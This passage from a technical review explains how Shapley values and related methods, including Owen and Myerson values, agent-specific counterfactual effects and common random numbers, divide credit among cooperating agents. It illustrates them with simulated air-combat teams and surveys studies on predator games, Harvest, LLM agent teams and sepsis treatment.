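| One teammate | 1/6 each | 0.15 (S), 0.15 (D) | 0.20 (L), 0.30 (D) | 0.10 (L), 0.20 (S) |
| Both teammates | 1/3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Shapley value | | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.133 |

For the sensor, for example, the sum is

$$\phi_S=\frac{0.20}{3}+\frac{0.20+0.30}{6}+\frac{0.25}{3}\approx 0.233$$

The sensor now leads, and the shooter has dropped from 0.583 to 0.133, level with the decoy. The full team still has the same three policies and wins the same 90% of fights. When absent aircraft were deleted, the shooter got credit for carrying the team's only weapons. A scripted pilot can fire those weapons too, so the shooter's score now covers only what its learned policy adds to the scripted pilot's shooting.

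The groups with a bonus also change. With deletion, every group with a bonus included the shooter. With the scripted pilot, the only pair with a bonus is the sensor and the decoy, which together gain 0.10 more than the sum of their separate gains. The decoy's score happens to be 0.133 in both games, which is 15% of the total in the first and 27% in the second.

Both sets of scores are correct, but they suit different decisions. Someone choosing which aircraft to protect from enemy fire needs the first set, because a lost aircraft takes its weapons with it. Something closer to the second set is needed to choose which learned policy to replace with a script. For a single replacement, the leave-one-out score is even more direct. Using the script in the shooter lowers performance by 10 percentage points, compared with 15 for the decoy and 25 for the sensor. Replacing the shooter's policy therefore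 causes the smallest drop, even though the shooter and decoy have the same Shapley value.

### Predators, harvesters and an idle agent

Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) ran an early test of these ideas on trained agents in *Collective eXplainable AI*. To score an agent, their algorithm draws a random group that includes it, runs one episode with that group, and runs another without the agent. The difference in the team's total reward is one sample of the agent's contribution, and the average over $M$ such samples is the estimate. Absent agents do nothing, act at random, or take the actions of a randomly chosen member of the group.

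The first environment was a chase in which three predators tried to catch one faster prey. Heuillet and colleagues trained five sets of policies with the same settings. Although the predators were equally fast and shared one reward, some caught the prey much more often than others, and their Shapley values ranked them in the same order as their catches. The researchers then set the predators' speeds to 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, against 1.3 for the prey. As expected, the fastest predator had the highest Shapley value and the slowest had a value near zero. When they varied the speed of a single predator, its Shapley value rose with its speed.

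The speed test is more convincing than the agreement with catch counts, because the researchers created the difference in speed themselves and knew which way the scores should move. Catch counts have the same flaw as kill counts. They give no credit to a predator that drives the prey towards a teammate, so a method that always agreed with them would be no improvement.

Because there were only three predators, Heuillet and colleagues could also calculate exact Shapley values. They estimated the average reward of each coalition from 1,000 episodes. When the predators had equal speeds, the sampled scores differed from the exact ones by about 5% on average. With unequal speeds, the difference was about 8% for the two faster predators and 53% for the slow one. The 53% difference matters little because the slow predator's score was near zero, so even a tiny error is a large percentage of it.

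The second environment, Harvest, is a small map on which six agents collect apples. If they strip a tree completely, it stops producing, so greedy agents hurt the whole team. When absent agents were made to do nothing, five of the six had similar scores and the sixth scored close to zero. This matched the sixth agent's behavior in the episodes, where it wandered about, harvested nothing and sometimes bumped into the edge of the map, which cost the team points. When the researchers removed it from the map entirely, the team's reward stayed at about 450 units and the other agents' scores barely changed.

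This is a test of the explanation, since a score from one set of runs correctly predicted the effect of a change in another. The prediction also carried over from an agent doing nothing to an agent being deleted, which is easier when the agent does almost nothing anyway. Heuillet and colleagues suggest that training only five agents might have worked as well, but their experiment doesn't settle that because it used the policies from the six-agent training run.

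They also calculated scores at intervals during training. After 2,000 training episodes, the agents' rewards had become less equal, and the Shapley values showed that one agent was contributing little. The method needs only the team's total reward, so it works even when nobody records individual rewards.

However, it was slow. For five Harvest agents on a six-core desktop processor, 100 samples per agent took about one hour, and 1,000 samples took about ten hours.

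### The effect of the exclusion rule

The three exclusion rules gave very different scores in Harvest. Scores with idle substitutes differed from scores with borrowed actions by 73.1 reward units on average, while the gap between random and borrowed actions was 20.5. If idle agents earn nothing, the six scores should average about 75 units (450 divided by six), so the larger gap is almost as big as a typical score.

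Heuillet and colleagues conclude that having absent agents do nothing is the most faithful choice. They argue that active substitutes lower the scores by doing damage, such as killing trees or hitting the map's borders. But by the efficiency axiom, exact Shapley values add up to the full team's reward minus the all-absent team's reward. The full team is the same under every rule, so the total can be lower only if the all-absent team earns more. If the substitutes did nothing but damage, that team would have a negative reward and the scores would add up to more than 450. A more likely explanation is that active substitutes pick some apples. Random harvesters do so by accident, and harvesters that borrow a trained agent's actions may do so rather well.

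The recommendation doesn't carry over easily to aircraft either, because an aircraft that flies straight on is a target and changes where the opponents go, while a harvester that stands still is mostly out of the way. The rule of borrowing from a teammate also doesn't cover the empty coalition, which has no trained teammate to borrow from.

Heuillet and colleagues also do not spell out how the algorithm samples coalitions. They mention a "random subset" of the agents and call $M$ the number of "coalition permutations". If the algorithm flips a coin to decide whether to include each teammate, every coalition is equally likely and the average estimates the Banzhaf index. To estimate the Shapley value, it has to make every coalition size equally likely, for instance by drawing a random order of all the agents and taking those ahead of the agent in question.

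The two indices differ a lot for six agents but only a little for three. With six, an agent's contribution when it joins the other five has a weight of 1/6 in the Shapley value but only 1/32 under coin flips. With three, the indices differ by one twelfth of the coefficient for the trio, so we can't tell which method the study used from its close agreement with the exact values for three predators. There are no exact values to compare the Harvest scores with.

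### When random play does better

*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) uses the same kind of game. Agents in the coalition follow their learned policies and the rest follow a baseline, which can be random, inactive or an older and weaker policy. The older policy would suit an analyst who wants to know which aircraft gained most from the latest round of training.

Weinberg's tests used a random baseline. In a grid game with two agents, the scores were 4.867 and 5.333, for a total of 10.20, while the team's actual result was 7.688. The total is higher because the scores add up to the team's improvement over two random agents, which would have ended up at about −2.5.

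The agents in these tests followed simple greedy rules with preset skill levels, and Weinberg admits the rules were not good enough for some of the tasks. In a chase with two predators, one scored 3.333 and the other −8.333. The team's average result rose from 0 to 8.33 when the lower-scoring predator acted at random. Weinberg takes this as a sign that the predator's learned strategy was interfering, though its rules were preset. Seven of the ten agents across the four test environments had negative scores, including all three traffic lights in a road simulation. These results show that random actions can work better than a weak policy, but not that the team would have been better off without those agents, because nobody removed them.

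MACIE also fits a statistical model to recorded episodes and uses it to predict how the other agents would react to a substitution. In the tests, this model explained 62% to 78% of the variation in the data. When the model replaces the simulator, its errors carry over into the explanation. Teams of two or three agents have only four or eight coalitions to simulate, so there is little reason to accept this extra source of error for them.

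### Removing a team member and replacing one

Lu and colleagues' study of language-model teams provides the clearest evidence that the reference matters. Each team had four or five agents with different roles, and some teams also had an orchestrator that divided the work and assembled the final answer. The tasks were planning in a game based on Minecraft, office work, research in a fixed collection of documents, and programming. The study compared four interventions: removing an agent, having another language model guess what would happen without it, giving it a different underlying model, and giving it an improved prompt.

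In every team with an orchestrator, removing it did more damage than any other removal, with Shapley values between −0.16 and −0.34. (Lu and colleagues score the effect of the intervention, so a loss is negative.) Replacing its model hardly mattered, with values between −0.04 and +0.03. Like the shooter in the example, the orchestrator has a role that the team needs filled, but a different model fills it about as well.

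The programming teams had a similar case. The coder was indispensable because no other agent could edit the program, but it offered little room for improvement. Removing it had a Shapley value of −0.62 or −0.64 in the two kinds of team without an orchestrator, while improving its prompt was worth only 0.02 to 0.03.

Lu and colleagues then tested whether the choice of reference matters in practice. They used the scores to pick one agent per team and gave it an improved prompt. When the scores came from removing agents, the teams solved 44.2% of their tasks on average. When the scores came from trying out the improved prompts, they solved 49.1% with Shapley values and 48.0% with leave-one-out scores. This supports choosing a reference that matches the change the analyst is considering, in air combat too.

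Lu and colleagues tried five smaller models as replacements in the Minecraft tasks and found that the rankings depended on which one they used, especially near the bottom. The smallest model produced almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it worked much like removing the agent. A scripted pilot that can barely fly would likewise give scores closer to those for an inactive aircraft, so an analyst who uses a script has to report which one.

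In the Minecraft tasks, the language model predicted what would happen without certain agents and was wrong in 30% to 52% of cases. Its errors were mostly predictions of success where the real team failed. More capable models weren't consistently more accurate. A trained critic estimates differently, but it would face a similar problem if an analyst used it to value teams that had never flown.

Some teams can't operate at all without a particular member. A common solution is to give the team a value of zero when that member is missing, but Lu and colleagues point out that this mixes an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running. The same problem arises with the commander in Selmonaj and colleagues' system, because without it nothing chooses between the fight and escape policies. The random choice that the opposing team used would be an obvious reference.

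### Flights and datalinks

The Shapley value treats every order of entry as equally likely, but real aircraft fly in groups called flights and exchange data over radio links that may connect only some of them. Two variants of the Shapley value account for this structure.

The Owen value applies to players in groups. The groups enter in random order, and all members of a group enter, also in random order, before the next group begins. Suppose the shooter and the sensor form one flight and the decoy flies alone. Only four of the six orders are possible: LSD, SLD, DLS and DSL. In the deletion game, the decoy adds 0.30 when it comes last and nothing when it comes first, so its Owen value is 0.15. The other two share the remaining 0.75, which is also the Shapley value of their flight counted as a single player.

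The Owen value is useful if an analyst would never split up one flight while judging another. For two flights of four aircraft, it also reduces the number of coalitions from 256 to 60, because it needs only those in which at least one flight is complete or entirely absent.

The Myerson value is for players in a network. If the members of a coalition have no path of links between them, the coalition breaks up into separate pieces, and its value is the sum of the pieces' values. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this new game. (If the all-absent team has a value other than zero, the analyst first subtracts it, or it would count once for every piece.)

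Suppose the sensor aircraft relays all data between the shooter and the decoy. Without the sensor, those two have no link, so the value of their coalition drops from the simulated 0.50 to $0.30+0=0.30$. The table compares the results for the deletion game.

| | Shooter | Sensor | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.583 | 0.183 | 0.133 |
| Owen value (shooter and sensor in one flight) | 0.575 | 0.175 | 0.150 |
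| Myerson value (sensor relays the data) | 0.550 | 0.250 | 0.100 |

The Myerson value gives the sensor credit for connecting the other two aircraft, but it is doubtful that the sensor deserves it. In the simulated fights, the shooter and the decoy won 50% of the time without a link between them, because a decoy can draw an opponent away without sending any data. The Myerson value replaces that measurement with the assumption that aircraft without a link can't help each other. If the simulator already models the datalink, the simulated win probabilities include the effect of a missing relay, and so the ordinary Shapley value takes it into account. Adding the win probabilities of unconnected groups also makes little sense, because the total can exceed 1.

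The case for the Myerson value is stronger when the aim is to save computation. Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez (2022), in *Towards a more efficient computation of individual attribute and policy contribution*, use it to explain cooperative teams, counting both the agents' policies and their attributes as players. This separates the contribution of an agent's policy from that of its attributes, which an aircraft's total score combines. For instance, the speed test with the predators changed an attribute but gave each predator only one score.

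With three aircraft, the players might be each aircraft's policy and two of its attributes, such as its turn rate and its rockets. These nine players can form 511 non-empty coalitions. If each attribute is linked only to its own aircraft's policy, and the three policies are linked to one another, only 130 of those coalitions are connected. The analyst would simulate those and calculate the value of any other coalition by adding the values of its connected parts. Each attribute also needs its own reference for when it is absent. Absent rockets could mean an aircraft without rockets, but every aircraft has a turn rate, so an "absent" turn rate has to mean some other rate, perhaps that of the slower-turning type.

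### How much the weights matter

In the example, the Owen and Myerson values leave the order of the three aircraft unchanged, while a different reference puts the sensor ahead of the shooter. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern. They compared rankings with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlations between Shapley, Owen and Myerson values ranged from 0.76 to 1.0.

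Some of this agreement holds by definition. In three of the four communication structures tested, every agent was linked to every other, or was treated as if it were, so the Myerson value equals the Shapley value. The Owen value also equals the Shapley value in the two structures without an orchestrator. The values sometimes differed in the remaining cases. For example, in the Minecraft teams that communicated only through an orchestrator, the correlation between Shapley and Myerson rankings fell to 0.37 for model replacement.

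Leave-one-out scores agreed fairly well with Shapley values, with average correlations from 0.66 to 0.82 depending on the intervention. Agreement was highest for removal, partly because many teams had one essential member that both methods ranked first. When Lu and colleagues kept that member in every coalition and compared only the others, the correlation fell by 0.113 on average.

Leave-one-out scores agreed less with Shapley values where agents duplicated each other. In the office tasks, two agents had the same role and tools, and the second added nothing once the first was there. The full team lost little from any single removal, so most agents had leave-one-out scores near zero. Smaller teams did need these agents, and the Shapley values reflected this. In the two structures without an orchestrator, the correlation between the leave-one-out and Shapley rankings was only 0.50 and 0.10.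 The two AC2s that fire at the same target present the same problem in air combat, and any team with spare aircraft is likely to have it.

The disagreement hardly mattered for choosing which agents to change. Lu and colleagues changed agents one after another in the order of each ranking and averaged the teams' success rates across the sequence. Rankings from leave-one-out scores did worse than rankings from Shapley values by just 0.004, on a typical average of 0.38. An analyst who only wants to know where to intervene can probably use leave-one-out scores, but they don't work for dividing credit among duplicates.

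Both kinds of score require rerunning the team with some members missing or replaced. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) object in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that removing or replacing an agent changes what the others see and therefore what they produce. If another agent can rebuild what the removed agent would have supplied, the score understates the removed agent's contribution to the original run. Jiang and colleagues instead trace which agents' statements the final answer drew on in a single recorded run.

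Air combat has no such chain of statements to trace. The analyst also wants to measure how the other aircraft react, since a decoy is valuable only because opponents respond to it. Still, the objection points to a real ambiguity, because when the decoy is absent and the shooter changes course, the drop in win probability reflects both the loss of the decoy and how well the shooter's policy copes without it. If the shooter had more practice flying alone, the win probability would drop less, and the decoy's score would be lower even though it flew exactly as before.

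## Which aircraft drove a single coordinated decision

Heuillet and colleagues admit that their averages over many episodes cannot explain a single engagement or action. They do not consider single episodes or actions comparable, because agents and environments behave partly at random and conditions differ between episodes.

That limit applies to the game they used, but an analyst can choose a different one. A simulator can load the recorded state from just before a decision and run many rollouts from there. The players in this game are the actions the aircraft took at that moment. The simulator replaces any action outside the coalition with a reference action, and from the next time step on, every aircraft follows its own policy again.

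Suppose that a left and a right aircraft approach an opponent, and that each aircraft chooses a new heading every ten seconds. At one time step both turn inwards in a pincer, and half a minute later the right aircraft shoots the opponent down. The reference action is to hold course. The invented kill probabilities from the recorded state are:

| Aircraft that turn inwards | neither | left | right | both |
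|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill probability | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The left turn adds 0.05 when counted first and 0.40 when counted second, so its Shapley value is 0.225. The right turn's Shapley value is 0.275. Together they make up the 0.50 that the pincer adds, including a 0.35 bonus for turning at the same time.

The effect of replacing a single action depends on the length of the time step, which is ten seconds here. If the aircraft could choose a new heading every second, one that was kept from turning at one step would probably turn at the next, so the replacement would change almost nothing. The analyst would then have to replace several consecutive actions, or a commander policy's order, which stays in force for longer.

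*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, 2025) measures importance without Shapley values. The method trains "masking agents" to randomize as many actions as they can while changing the team's reward as little as possible, so the actions they don't randomize are the important ones. Two aircraft that duplicate each other could be a problem for this method, because the mask can randomize either one as long as it leaves the other alone, and which one it randomizes may depend on chance during training.

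### Moving the aircraft one at a time

Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, score actions without running any alternatives. Their Intended Cooperation Values measure how one agent's action changes the situation of the others within a single time step. A recording contains only the state before the joint action and the state after it, so the method builds artificial states in between:

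1. Put the agents in a random order.
2. Move the first agent to its recorded next position and leave the others where they were.
3. Measure what this changed for the agents that have yet to move.
4. Move the next agent, measure again, and continue down the order.

Let $s_{(k)}$ be the state after $k$ agents have moved, and let $C$ be the set of agents that come after agent $i$ in the order $\sigma$. If agent $i$ moves in position $k$, its contribution is

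$$\Delta\nu_i=\nu(C,s_{(k)})-\nu(C,s_{(k-1)})$$

The last agent in an order has nobody left to affect, so the method skips that case. Of the $n!$ orders, $(n-1)!$ put agent $i$ last. The score is the average over the remaining orders and over the $T$ time steps of the episode:

$$\Phi_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\;\sum_{\sigma:\,C\neq\varnothing}\frac{1}{n!-(n-1)!}\,\Delta\nu_i$$

Selmonaj and colleagues use three versions of $\nu$. The value version adds up the critics' estimates for the agents in $C$, or uses the single estimate if the team shares one critic:

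$$\nu_v=\sum_{j\in C}V^j(s)$$

The certainty version needs only the policies. It starts from the entropy $H$ of each agent's action probabilities, which is zero when one action is certain and reaches its maximum, $\log|A^j|$, when all of the agent's actions are equally likely:

$$\nu_p=\sum_{j\in C}\left[\log|A^j|-H\big(\pi^j(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

If the right aircraft can only turn inwards or hold course, and the left aircraft's move raises its probability of turning inwards from 60% to 80%, the entropy of its choice drops from 0.97 to 0.72 bits. The left aircraft's contribution is the difference, 0.25 bits.

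The consensus version measures how much two agents agree by placing both policies in the same position, first one agent's and then the other's, and comparing their action probabilities.

All the agents choose their actions before the first one moves, and those actions never change. An intermediate state therefore shows only how a teammate would act, or how good its prospects would be, if it could see an earlier agent's move before choosing its own. The critic's estimate is also hypothetical because it assumes that every agent chooses a new action from the intermediate state. Selmonaj and colleagues acknowledge that fully consistent values would require a separate critic trained on the intermediate steps.

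These choices imply a reference in which the absent aircraft stays at its position from the previous time step, rather than holding course or following a script. At 600 knots an aircraft covers about 3 km in ten seconds, so the left aircraft would gain or lose credit for those 3 km even if it flew straight on.

Weapons are harder for the method to handle because it assumes that each action changes only the state of the agent that takes it, and a cannon shot changes the state of its target. In a state rebuilt from a recording, the destroyed opponent disappears at its own turn in the order rather than the shooter's, so the shooter gets no credit for the kill. Selmonaj and colleagues say their assumptions about sequential moves may hold only in simple environments, and they rebuild the intermediate states afterwards for more complex ones.

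The policy-based versions would also have little to measure in the air combat systems from the first section. In the three-dimensional system, the low-level policies receive no data on teammates, so moving the left aircraft doesn't change the right aircraft's action probabilities, and the certainty score is zero however well the pincer works. In the two-dimensional system, aircraft of the same type share a fight policy, so they agree perfectly when put in the same position. The two types have different sets of actions and can't be compared this way. The commander policies are better candidates because they receive data on teammates.

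### Certainty and value in three games

Selmonaj and colleagues used foraging, tag and football to test whether certainty could substitute for value when no critic or reward is available.

In the foraging game, agents have to surround an apple and pick it up at the same moment. In one state, an agent moved into place below the apple, which raised the critics' estimates for the whole team and made everyone's next action more certain, presumably because it showed the others which apple to go for. Over 500 episodes, agents mostly helped their teammates while making them more certain. The evidence that the two measures match is a visual comparison of plots rather than a correlation coefficient.

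Greater certainty did not go with better prospects in tag, where predators chase prey, again over 500 episodes. As predators approached, prey became more certain of their next action because they had fewer ways to escape, while their prospects got worse. Among predators, lower certainty went with success, apparently because keeping several options open was an advantage. The opponent in a pincer would probably behave like the prey, and a teammate under attack might too. A rise in certainty can therefore mean that an aircraft has received help or that it has run out of options.

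The theory has a related problem because Selmonaj and colleagues equate the change in certainty with mutual information, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Mutual information is an average and is never negative, but a single action can make a teammate less certain. The equation can therefore hold only on average over the actions the agent might have taken.

For football, Selmonaj and colleagues used a strong existing team of learned players, 50 long matches, and a fixed order in which opponents moved first, teammates second and the player with the ball last. In a timeline of one match, opponents lowered the ball player's value and certainty just before it scored, while teammates made it more certain about shooting. Averaged over the 50 matches, neither group had a noticeable effect on either measure. Selmonaj and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but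 note that contributions can cancel out in an average. The timeline does show effects in both directions. As in Heuillet and colleagues' method, the averages don't show effects on single decisions.

### Why these scores do not add up

Selmonaj and colleagues list the four Shapley axioms in an appendix but don't show that their scores satisfy them. The rule about the last mover breaks efficiency. This is easiest to see with a shared critic, where the changes in $V$ in any order add up to the full change over the time step only if the last change is included.

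In a team of two, the rule leaves each aircraft with a single order, the one in which it moves first. Suppose the critic's estimates during the pincer are:

| Aircraft that have moved | neither | left | right | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's estimate | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The method gives the left aircraft a score of 0.01 and the right one 0.02, although the estimate rose by 0.10. The missing 0.07 is the bonus for moving together, so the method ignores the coordination that the analyst wants to explain. The Shapley values would be 0.045 and 0.055, which add up to the full 0.10.

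Larger teams lose less of a pair's bonus. With a shared critic, each position from first to second-last has a weight of $1/(n-1)$, so a bonus for a pair counts for $(n-2)/(n-1)$ of its size, which is half in a team of three and three quarters in a team of five. A bonus that requires every agent never counts, whatever the team's size, because it appears only when the last agent moves, and the last position has no weight. The scores still satisfy symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity.

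When each agent has its own critic, as in foraging, there is no common total to divide. In a team of three, an agent that moves first gets a score for its effect on two teammates, and an agent that moves second for its effect on one. The scores never include an agent's effect on its own prospects. They can still show whether an action tended to help the others, but an analyst shouldn't read them as shares of a result.

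### Changing one action in a recorded engagement

Both the rollouts and the Intended Cooperation Values leave out how this particular engagement would have gone if the left aircraft had held course. To answer that, an analyst has to keep everything that the change doesn't affect, including luck. Triantafyllou and colleagues, whose hospital case came up earlier, do this with a structural causal model. In such a model, every state and action is a fixed function of what came before and a noise term that represents chance:

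$$S_t=f(S_{t-1},A_{t-1},U^S_t),\qquad A_{i,t}=f(S_t,U^A_{i,t})$$

The calculation has three steps. The analyst draws noise values that fit the recording, replaces the action, and recomputes everything that follows with the same noise. Many different noise values usually fit one recording, so the result is an average over many draws. If $Y$ is the outcome and $\tau$ the recording, the total counterfactual effect of the replacement action $a$ is

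$$\text{TCFE}_a=\mathbb{E}[Y_a\mid\tau]-Y(\tau)$$

The recorded pincer produced a kill, so $Y(\tau)=1$. Suppose the kill probability falls to 0.35 when the left aircraft holds course and the luck stays the same. The total effect of holding course is then −0.65, which includes both the change in the left aircraft's position and everything both aircraft did differently afterwards.

To separate these, Triantafyllou and colleagues add another run. The left aircraft turns inwards as recorded, but from the next time step on, both aircraft take the actions they would have taken if it had held course. Let $Y_I$ be the outcome of this mixed run. The decomposition is

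$$\text{TCFE}_a=\big(\mathbb{E}[Y_I\mid\tau]-Y(\tau)\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}[Y_a\mid\tau]-\mathbb{E}[Y_I\mid\tau]\big)$$

The first bracket is the total agent-specific effect, the part that passes through the agents' later actions. The second bracket is the part that passes through the state of the environment. The paper writes this second part as minus a "reverse state-specific effect". If the mixed run has a kill probability of 0.50, the agents' part is −0.50 and the state's part is −0.15.

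The Shapley value then divides the agents' part. Agents in the coalition take the later actions from the run in which the left aircraft held course, and the others repeat their recorded actions:

| Aircraft with changed later actions | neither | left | right | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill probability | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The right aircraft's score is −0.35, the average of −0.30 and −0.40, and the left aircraft's is −0.15. So more than half of the left turn's total effect occurred through what the right aircraft did next.

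*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) explains why the mixed run is needed. A simpler method would fix one agent's later actions and block the changed action's direct influence on the state. An agent that reacts only to the state would then always score zero, because the change never reaches it. If the method does not block that influence, an agent that never responds can get credit. The problem is serious for aircraft, which can react only to where a teammate goes.

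The theorem's proof simply adds and subtracts $\mathbb{E}[Y_I\mid\tau]$. Whether the split is meaningful depends on the mixed run, in which aircraft fly manoeuvres suited to a different situation. The right aircraft flies as if its partner had held course, and in a tight formation the two might collide.

The split also depends on which part the analyst changes first. Suppose the analyst changes the state first, by making the left aircraft hold course while both aircraft repeat their later recorded actions, and the kill probability is 0.60. The state's part is then −0.40, which leaves −0.25 for the agents and reduces their share of the total effect from 77% to 38%. In the theorem, the agents' actions always change first, and any interaction counts toward the state's part. Averaging over the two orders would give Shapley values for the state and for the agents as a group, but Triantafyllou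 and colleagues apply the Shapley value only among the agents.

### Results from a gridworld and a hospital

Triantafyllou and colleagues first tested the decomposition in a gridworld, where two actors fetch coloured objects and a language model planner tells them what to do. Some cells carry random penalties, which are much smaller for an actor with an object of the matching colour. In the recorded run, both actors delivered pink objects for a total reward of 183.2. The researchers then made the second actor pick up a green object instead. The planner responded by sending that actor to the green delivery point, and one sampled rerun ended with a reward of 199.0.

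The Shapley split assigned all of the agents' part of the effect to the second actor. The first actor scored zero because it did not react to the change. The planner reacted but also scored zero because it can't act on the environment directly. When the researchers changed the planner's instruction instead of the actor's choice, the total effect was the same, and all of it passed through the second actor's later actions.

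The planner scores zero by definition, because each coalition fixes the actors' actions directly and a new instruction cannot change them. The commander in the air combat systems would score zero for the same reason if an analyst counted it as a separate agent. To measure the commander's contribution, an analyst has to either treat the commander and its aircraft as one agent or change the commander's order and measure the total effect.

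The state's part can also be split, but over time steps. Each step gets a share based on how much knowing its random outcome would reduce uncertainty about the effect. In the gridworld, the method picked out the four steps at which the second actor crossed penalty cells. In an air combat simulator, it would tend to pick out shots, since hits are random. A fully predictable event would get no share, even if it was decisive.

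The other test used the simulated treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the case described earlier, the exact split is 45.6% through the later decisions of the clinician and the AI and 54.4% through the patient's condition. The 45.6% consists of about 26.5% through the AI's later decisions and 19% through the clinician's. Almost all the uncertainty about the patient's share concerns the patient's state at step 13.

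For a broader test, Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated 600 failed treatments and found 8,728 alternative actions with a total effect of at least 0.8. For each action, they measured the effect through the clinician alone and the effect through the AI alone. The sum of the two differed from the agents' joint effect by up to 95%. These gaps show that the clinician's and the AI's responses often interact, so an analyst can't measure each response alone and treat the results as shares. The Shapley scores always added up to the joint effect, as the efficiency axiom guarantees, but that doesn't show that they divide the interaction correctly.

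The researchers also varied how often the clinician overruled the AI. The clinician's share fell as their trust in the AI rose, reaching zero at full trust. This is the expected direction, although any sensible rule would give a score of zero to a clinician who never intervenes.

### Dividing credit for both turns

The decomposition explains how the left turn affected the outcome, but it doesn't divide the credit for the pincer. The −0.35 that passes through the right aircraft measures that aircraft's response to the left turn, and the effect of its own inward turn needs a separate calculation. Suppose that with the same luck, the kill probability falls to 0.30 if only the right aircraft holds course. The total effects are then −0.65 for the left aircraft and −0.70 for the right. They add up to −1.35, even though the kill probability can fall by at most 1.

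Shah (2026) encountered the same problem with language-model agents in *Causal Agent Replay*. In a test model with a known answer, a failure occurred only if two steps both went wrong. Effects measured one step at a time added up to more than the total effect. Sampled Shapley values assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those two steps and about zero to an irrelevant step. They summed to 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91.

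Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, combine Shapley values with recorded luck. Their players are the successive actions of a single agent in one recorded run, but the formula works equally well for simultaneous actions. If the kill probability would be 0.25 with both aircraft holding course, the results for the pincer are:

| | Left turn | Right turn | Sum |
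|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, recorded luck | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Shapley value, new luck | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.50 |
| Effect of changing one turn, recorded luck | 0.65 | 0.70 | 1.35 |

The first row is the most direct answer to the reviewer's question about this kill. It divides the difference between what happened and what would probably have happened without either turn. The second row is more useful to someone who expects to face the same situation again.

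Both rows depend on the reference action. During training, Li and colleagues use new draws from the agent's own policy as the reference, which measures whether this action mattered compared with what the agent usually does. If both agents turned inwards 99% of the time in this state, new draws would almost always reproduce the pincer, and both scores would be close to zero. Holding course is a better reference for an analyst who wants to know why the manoeuvre worked.

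An analyst who reruns an engagement with one action changed also has to separate the effect of that action from later chance differences. In the pincer, rerunning the fight with both turns unchanged but new random draws produces a kill only 70% of the time, so the kill probability drops by 0.30 even though no action has changed. Shah points out that this makes even irrelevant early steps look important, because redoing one of them also redoes the decisive step that follows. To address this, he looks for the latest step whose effect is still clearly different from zero. In a simulator, the analyst can also keep the later random draws fixed.

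### Replaying with the same random numbers

A simulator has a great advantage over a hospital record because an analyst can save its random numbers instead of inferring them from the recording. The trained policies are also available, so the aircraft and the opponent can all react to the change.

Starting the rerun with the same random seed isn't enough, however. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain why in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, using disease simulations. A seed fixes a sequence of numbers, and the program takes the next one whenever it needs one. If the rerun has one more or one fewer event, every later event gets a different number. In air combat, removing a single shot could change the random number used for every later shot, including shots by aircraft on the far side of the map.

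They solve this by calculating each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "right aircraft, time step 212, cannon". The same event then gets the same number in both runs, whatever happened before it. They also suggest testing this by adding random draws that the simulation doesn't use. If the outcome changes, the runs aren't properly matched, though an unchanged outcome doesn't prove that they are.

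Matching also saves computation. In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) needed less than a tenth as many runs to reach a given precision in some applications. Air combat might benefit less, because a small change in course can soon lead to an entirely different fight, and events that occur in only one of the two runs have no counterpart to match. Independent random numbers are still valid for estimating average effects from a recorded state, but they require more runs.

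### What a recording leaves open

Even with a perfect record of the random numbers, a rerun needs an assumption about how the same luck would play out in a different situation. Suppose an AC2, whose cannon hits 85% of the time, made the recorded kill, and in the rerun an AC1 with a 70% chance takes the shot. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume noise monotonicity, meaning that the possible outcomes have a fixed order and a higher noise value never produces a lower outcome. For a cannon, this amounts to a hit whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below the hit probability. A recorded hit means the number was below 0.85, so the chance that it was also below 0.70, making the AC1's shot a hit, is 0.70/0.85, or about 82%.

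Li and colleagues reuse a recorded result only when the state and action exactly match the recording. Otherwise they draw again, which gives the AC1 a 70% chance. Both assumptions produce the same hit rates in ordinary simulations, so flight data can't show which is right. Because positions are continuous, an aircraft that changes course will almost never return to exactly the recorded state, so under Li and colleagues' rule everything after the changed turn is a new rollout.

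The theory behind agent-specific effects assumes a finite number of possible states, but positions and speeds are continuous. This may matter less if movement follows fixed equations, because then only the shots and the policies' random choices need noise terms. But an AC1's 468 actions have no natural order. Listing them differently would leave their probabilities unchanged, yet the same random number could select a different action in the rerun.

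Triantafyllou and colleagues found that a wrong order could cause significant errors in the scores in a game where six agents move through a graph. Exactly reversing the correct order did little harm, as the mathematics predicts, because a reversed order still pairs the same outcomes. In the sepsis study, five other random orders gave similar average percentages. This supports the general findings, but individual scores could still have changed, and someone reviewing a single engagement relies on those.

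The analyst also has to choose whether to treat the opponent as part of the environment or as an agent. If it is part of the environment, its response to the pincer counts toward the state's part of the effect. If it is an agent, it gets its own Shapley score, and in the mixed run it repeats its actions from another run instead of reacting to what it sees. The total effect is the same either way.

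A rerun against a learned opponent can at least use the same policy, but a human opponent, such as a pilot flying against the agents in VR-Forces, can't return to the same moment with the same knowledge and state of mind. The analyst would need a model of that pilot to estimate how the fight would have continued, and any errors in the model would affect the scores of both aircraft.

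## Which observation drove an aircraft's action

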